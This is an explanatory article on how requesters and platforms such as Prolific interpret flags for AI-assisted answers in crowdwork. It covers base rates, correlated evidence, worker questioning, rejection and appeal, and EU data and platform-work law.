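Prolific's internal audits suggest that fewer than 1% of answers on the platform are AI-assisted. If that is right, and the check works as well in live studies as it did in testing, more than 40% of its flags are on genuine answers. A requester who collects long written explanations probably sees more AI use than the platform average, and so can trust a flag more. But nobody should read "98.7%" as the chance that a particular flagged worker used AI.

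A test with no known false positives has the same problem. None of the 211 people whom researchers supervised in person failed the typing test for AI agents, but the test could still wrongly flag about 1.4% of humans. If 1% of the respondents in a pool were agents and the test caught all of them, then at that error rate only 42% of the respondents it flagged would be agents.

Large numbers of live submissions can narrow this range. Haycraft Mee reports that Prolific's separate check for agents has covered more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one genuine submission in 2,500. But the share of flags that are correct is still unknown. If only one submission in 10,000 came from an agent, three quarters of the flags would be mistakes.

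### Counting the same fact twice

When a worker triggers two tests, multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the tests are independent both among human answers and among AI-made ones. This means that within each group, knowing the result of one test doesn't help to predict the other.

Suppose that 70% of AI-made answers and 5% of human ones contain a long paste. The likelihood ratio is 14, so if 5% of the pool is AI-made, a paste raises the probability of AI use to 42%. Suppose also that a low keystroke count occurs at the same two rates. For an answer with both signs, multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 196 and a probability of 91%.

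That second figure is wrong because it treats the two signs as independent. A worker who pastes a long answer has no reason to type it, so nearly every human answer with a long paste also has a low keystroke count. Both signs therefore appear together in about 5% of human answers, not 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The low count adds almost no evidence beyond the paste, and the probability stays near 42%.

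WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at a university laboratory in Vienna, recommends using several indicators instead of a single flag. This is good advice if the indicators measure different things. Pastes, missing keystrokes and tab switches before a paste mostly measure the same thing. A classifier score adds more evidence, though it can be wrong about the same answers as a paste rule. If an unconnected worker submitted the same unusual paragraph, that adds even more, because drafting offline would not explain the match.

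A requester with answers of known origin can count how often the signs appear together instead of assuming they are independent. If 9 of 200 answers known to be human-written show both a long paste and a low keystroke count, the joint false positive rate is about 4.5%, whatever the separate rates are.

Repeated flags against one worker are also hard to interpret. If Prolific's check wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine submissions at random, an honest worker who completed 100 studies with the check would have a 45% chance of at least one wrong flag and a 12% chance of two or more. In practice, the errors probably cluster on certain workers. Someone who dictates every answer, or always drafts in a word processor, may be flagged in study after study. Ten such flags are evidence of a habit, but they provide little evidence about whether it involves a chatbot.

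### What each kind of evidence supports

The evidence in a log differs in how directly it bears on authorship, so the requester needs to know which innocent explanation is still open:

| Evidence | What it supports | Innocent explanation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's button label in the pasted text | The text passed through a chatbot | The worker had their own answer translated or corrected | The task's rules, and an earlier draft |
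| Logged keys that cannot produce the answer | The worker did not type the answer into the box | Own draft, dictation, a grammar extension or a faulty script | The browser's input events, a test with the worker's own tools, or a dated draft |
| A paste of unknown content | Some text came from the clipboard | A quotation from the source, a moved sentence or personal notes | The saved text of the paste, compared with the source and with earlier text |
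| A tab switch | The worker left the page | Email, a dictionary or another task | Very little, unless a paste follows |
| A high classifier score | The wording resembles AI text | Formal or second-language writing | The classifier's errors on older human answers, or a second answer from the same worker |

A tab switch alone should not count against a worker. Only the button label is evidence of chatbot use, and the requester still has to check whether the rules allowed help with wording.

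Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) tells researchers to separate almost certainly fraudulent responses from suspicious but ambiguous ones, and to document the indicators they rely on. Its examples of near-certain fraud are impossible completion times, duplicate identifiers and bursts of near-identical submissions, and they do not include a writing style that seems artificial.

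Asking the worker takes little effort, but a denial alone is weak evidence of honesty. In the second Prolific experiment on medical summaries, 35% of flagged workers admitted using AI. If that rate is typical of AI users, about 65% of them would deny it, as would presumably all honest workers. A denial then multiplies the odds that the worker used AI by 0.65, which lowers a probability of 87% only to about 81%.

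It is more useful to ask a worker how they wrote the answer than to accuse them. The requester can ask without mentioning what is in the log, then compare the reply with it. If the worker says they dictated the answer, the log should contain a series of phrases entered over several minutes. If it contains a single insertion of 560 characters instead, the requester can ask about that. A worker who says they used a word processor may have a dated draft, but many honest people don't keep drafts, so a missing one doesn't prove that the worker used AI.

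A second, paid task can test some explanations for a flag. Suppose a classifier flagged an answer that the worker claims to have written unaided. The requester offers a similar item, and the log of the new answer shows typing, pauses and a change of argument halfway through. If the classifier flags that answer too, the worker's style is a good explanation for the first flag. If it doesn't, the requester has learned less, because people write differently from one item to the next. An ordinary log on the second task can't establish how the worker wrote the first answer.

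### What requesters do

Most requesters who suspect AI use act on weaker evidence than this. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated answers relied mainly on writing style and fast completion (63.6% cited each), and 43.2% cited text that seemed too fluent or generic. Nine (20.5%) had the best evidence, admissions from the workers themselves.

The researchers could report more than one response to the problem:

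| What they did | Share of the 44 |
|---|---:|
| Excluded the answers | 56.8% |
| Kept the answers with a label | 27.3% |
| Set the answers aside for separate analysis | 25.0% |
| Kept the answers without special treatment | 13.6% |
| Rejected the submissions | 38.6% |
| Blocked the workers | 38.6% |
| Withheld payment | 15.9% |
| Confronted the workers | 15.9% |
| Reported or flagged the workers on the platform | 15.9% |
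| Took no action against the workers | 29.5% |

Seventeen researchers rejected work but only seven confronted a worker, so at least ten apparently rejected work without raising it with the worker. The survey does not show how many of those rejections were mistaken.

Velutharambath and colleagues criticize penalties based on unreliable signals, but call fast completion a robust sign of low effort that warrants exclusion. That may hold for people who click through at random, but fast completion is a poor reason to accuse someone of using AI, since the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slower.

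The survey is small, and volunteers who considered AI use a problem were more likely to answer. Most respondents worked in language technology. The share who rejected work, 38.6%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 55%. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to refrain.

### Rejection, payment and appeal on the platforms

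Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* separates two decisions that requesters often treat as one. Rejecting a submission withholds the payment and counts against the worker, who loses access to the platform after too many rejections. Excluding an answer from the analysis does not affect the worker's payment or record. Prolific advises excluding answers that merely seem suspicious, and states that suspicion alone is not grounds for rejection.

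The requester still needs a rule for excluding answers, ideally one written before seeing the data. Otherwise, the requester can easily drop the answers that spoil a result. Prolific recommends running the analysis with and without the doubtful answers, as do Velutharambath and colleagues. If the conclusion changes, readers need to know that it depends on which workers the requester believed.

Prolific's check labels each submission High, Mixed or Low in authenticity, or returns no result. For a Mixed label, the company tells the requester to examine the flagged answers and consider the worker's explanation. For a Low label, it advises the requester to confirm the result with a brief manual review and reject the submission. But the requester has little evidence to review. The results identify which answers the check flagged, but Haycraft Mee concedes that it is difficult to judge authenticity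 by reading. A requester who kept a separate keystroke log has much more evidence to review.

Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists a failed authenticity check as a valid reason for rejection. It does not list evidence from a requester's own logs, and Prolific warns elsewhere that typing and focus checks built by requesters are not enough on their own to justify rejecting anyone. A requester who finds a chatbot's button label in pasted text would be wise to send that evidence to Prolific before rejecting the work.

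Prolific accepts speed as a reason for rejection only if the worker finished more than three standard deviations below the mean time. In a study with a mean of ten minutes and a standard deviation of four, that cutoff is 10 − 3 × 4 = −2 minutes, so no worker could be rejected for speed. The rule protects fast workers well, and it makes completion time nearly useless as a reason for refusing to pay. Prolific also caps the number of rejections, and *How do I reject or return a submission?* asks requesters who want a higher cap to send in the questions, the answers and the worker IDs.

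Prolific describes the check differently to workers. In *What are authenticity checks?*, a help page for participants, the company calls a flag "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision". But each flag leads to a warning, and repeated flags may lead to a temporary ban from all studies, which the support team cannot lift or shorten. Prolific promises a manual review before it puts an account on hold, but does not promise one before a temporary ban. On an older page, Prolific told workers that the system was "highly accurate (98.7%)", which confuses precision with accuracy.

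A worker who disputes a rejection must first write to the requester and wait up to seven days, according to Prolific's *What do I do if my study was rejected?*. The worker can then open a dispute, and Prolific may contact the requester. If the worker wins, Prolific removes the rejection and pays the fee. Otherwise, the decision is final unless there is new evidence, and the worker might not receive a notice.

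New evidence is hard to find because the worker has no copy of the behavioural record and, according to Prolific's page of the same title for researchers, the company itself can access only the check's result. In a dispute over a wrong flag, neither side seems able to examine the pastes or tab switches that led to it.

On the same page, Prolific advises against using the text check when a task needs only very short answers or asks people to consult outside sources. But both checks are on by default for every study on AI Task Builder, the company's tool for annotation tasks. A requester who asks annotators to verify a claim on the web and explain the result in a sentence will get flags that are unreliable by Prolific's own guidance, unless the requester turns the checks off.

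Amazon Mechanical Turk gave workers less protection. Under its agreement, a requester needed "good cause" to reject work, but Amazon took no responsibility for settling disputes. The requester owned the work as soon as the worker had done it, and so could keep an answer even after rejecting it.

Workers described the consequences of rejection long before anyone suspected them of using chatbots. *Taking A HIT* (2016) analysed 437 comments by MTurk workers and identified rejection as a major risk. Unclear instructions and technical errors caused rejections, as did dishonest requesters. Workers protected themselves by avoiding new requesters and warning one another. *Mass rejections are still very real*, by the MTurk workers' organization Turkopticon, recounts how a requester rejected all the work done by a group of workers. Some workers got the rejections reversed, while others never learned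 the cause. In Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, workers complain of reasons for rejection as vague as "Wrong Answer".

As far as the accounts show, these rejections were not for AI use, but they are still a fair guide to the harm a wrongful flag can do. A rejected worker can lose more than one fee, because many requesters admit only workers with an approval rate above 98%. Someone with 990 approvals out of 1,000 tasks has a rate of 99%. Another 15 rejections from one requester would lower it to 97.5% and shut the worker out of tasks from other requesters who had no part in the dispute.

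### Consent and personal data

A requester who plans to withhold pay based on a log should tell workers before they start. Northeastern University calls wrongly withheld pay an ethical harm and tells researchers to follow any conditions for payment in the consent form. In *Ethical Approaches to Obtain High-Quality Crowdsourced Data*, Agley, co-author of a checklist for ethically rejecting crowd participants, advises researchers to disclose those conditions to their ethics board as well. Workers also need to know what the script records, including deleted text and pasted content.

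The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. A keystroke log stored under a worker's platform ID normally qualifies, even if the requester never learns the worker's name. The preamble to the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), lists keystrokes among the sources of "biometrics-based" personal data, alongside voice and gait.

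That is a wider category than *biometric data* in the GDPR, which must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A program that uses pauses to distinguish composing from copying does not try to identify anyone, so its data probably fall outside the narrower category. That changes if the program uses typing rhythm to identify the typist. The directive bans platforms from identifying a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people's data, which would rule out searching all accounts for a matching typist. Platforms may still check whether the current typist matches the account holder's own earlier samples where the GDPR allows it.

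Consent is a weak legal basis for collecting and using these logs. According to the directive's preamble, platform workers often cannot refuse without harming their position, so platforms should not rely on their consent to process personal data. That passage concerns platforms, but a worker who must accept a requester's script to get paid has little more freedom to refuse. An ethics consent form is still useful for informing workers, but the requester may need a different legal basis for the logging.

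Workers who dictate or use other assistive software are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. Prolific acknowledges that accessibility tools can cause a Mixed result on its agent check, and it tells requesters not to run the check on studies that require them. Most annotation tasks don't require these tools, but some workers use them anyway. Clearing a worker who was wrongly flagged for this reason depends on the requester asking whether they used one.

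Asking how a worker entered an answer needs care, because health and disability are sensitive information. The directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to infer a worker's disability or state of health. A requester can ask every worker "Did you type, dictate or paste this answer?" without asking why. Asking everyone also means that nobody has to disclose a disability to respond to an accusation.

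### Whether the Platform Work Directive applies

The preamble to the Platform Work Directive mentions crowdwork platforms and gives tagging as an example of their tasks. The directive applies wherever the platform is based, as long as the person does the work in the EU. Its rules on automated monitoring and decisions also protect self-employed people. It therefore seems to cover a platform that distributes paid annotation and monitors how workers do it. Its coverage of paid participation in academic surveys is less certain, because a platform could argue that this is research participation and not work.

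The European Union's definition of an automated decision-making system includes software that only *supports* a decision with significant effects on workers, such as one about their earnings or accounts. A check that leads a requester to reject work could qualify even though a person clicks the button. Several duties would follow, some of which sit awkwardly with current practice at Prolific:

| What the directive requires of a platform | Prolific's published practice |
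|---|---|
| Tell workers the main parameters of the system and their relative importance | Names pasting and tab switching, but keeps some measures secret to prevent workarounds |
| Have a human being take any decision to restrict an account | Promises human review before an account hold, but not before a temporary ban |
| Give written reasons for refusing payment, by the day the refusal takes effect | Workers see the reason "Failed authenticity check" |
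| Answer a request for review in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks | Requester has seven days first, mediation may take longer, and a worker who loses may get no notice |

The temporary bans are the clearest problem. The directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, so a temporary ban counts. If software imposes the ban after a set number of flags, it would conflict with the rule that a human must decide. The rule on reasons is less clear-cut, because "Failed authenticity check" is a reason of sorts but hardly explains what the worker did.

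It is harder to tell whether the directive covers a script that a requester adds to a task page. The directive imposes duties on platforms, even when an outside company runs the system for them, but a requester normally logs keystrokes for its own purposes. The GDPR still covers that log. The platform's duties might apply when it acts on the requester's rejection by withholding pay or restricting the account, but the text is unclear on this.

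Most workers cannot yet enforce these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026).

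Elsewhere in the EU, workers have to rely mainly on the GDPR. It entitles them to human intervention and a chance to contest a decision, but only when the decision rests solely on automated processing. An automatic temporary ban may meet that condition. The condition is harder to establish when a requester glances at a Low label and rejects the work, because a person was nominally involved.
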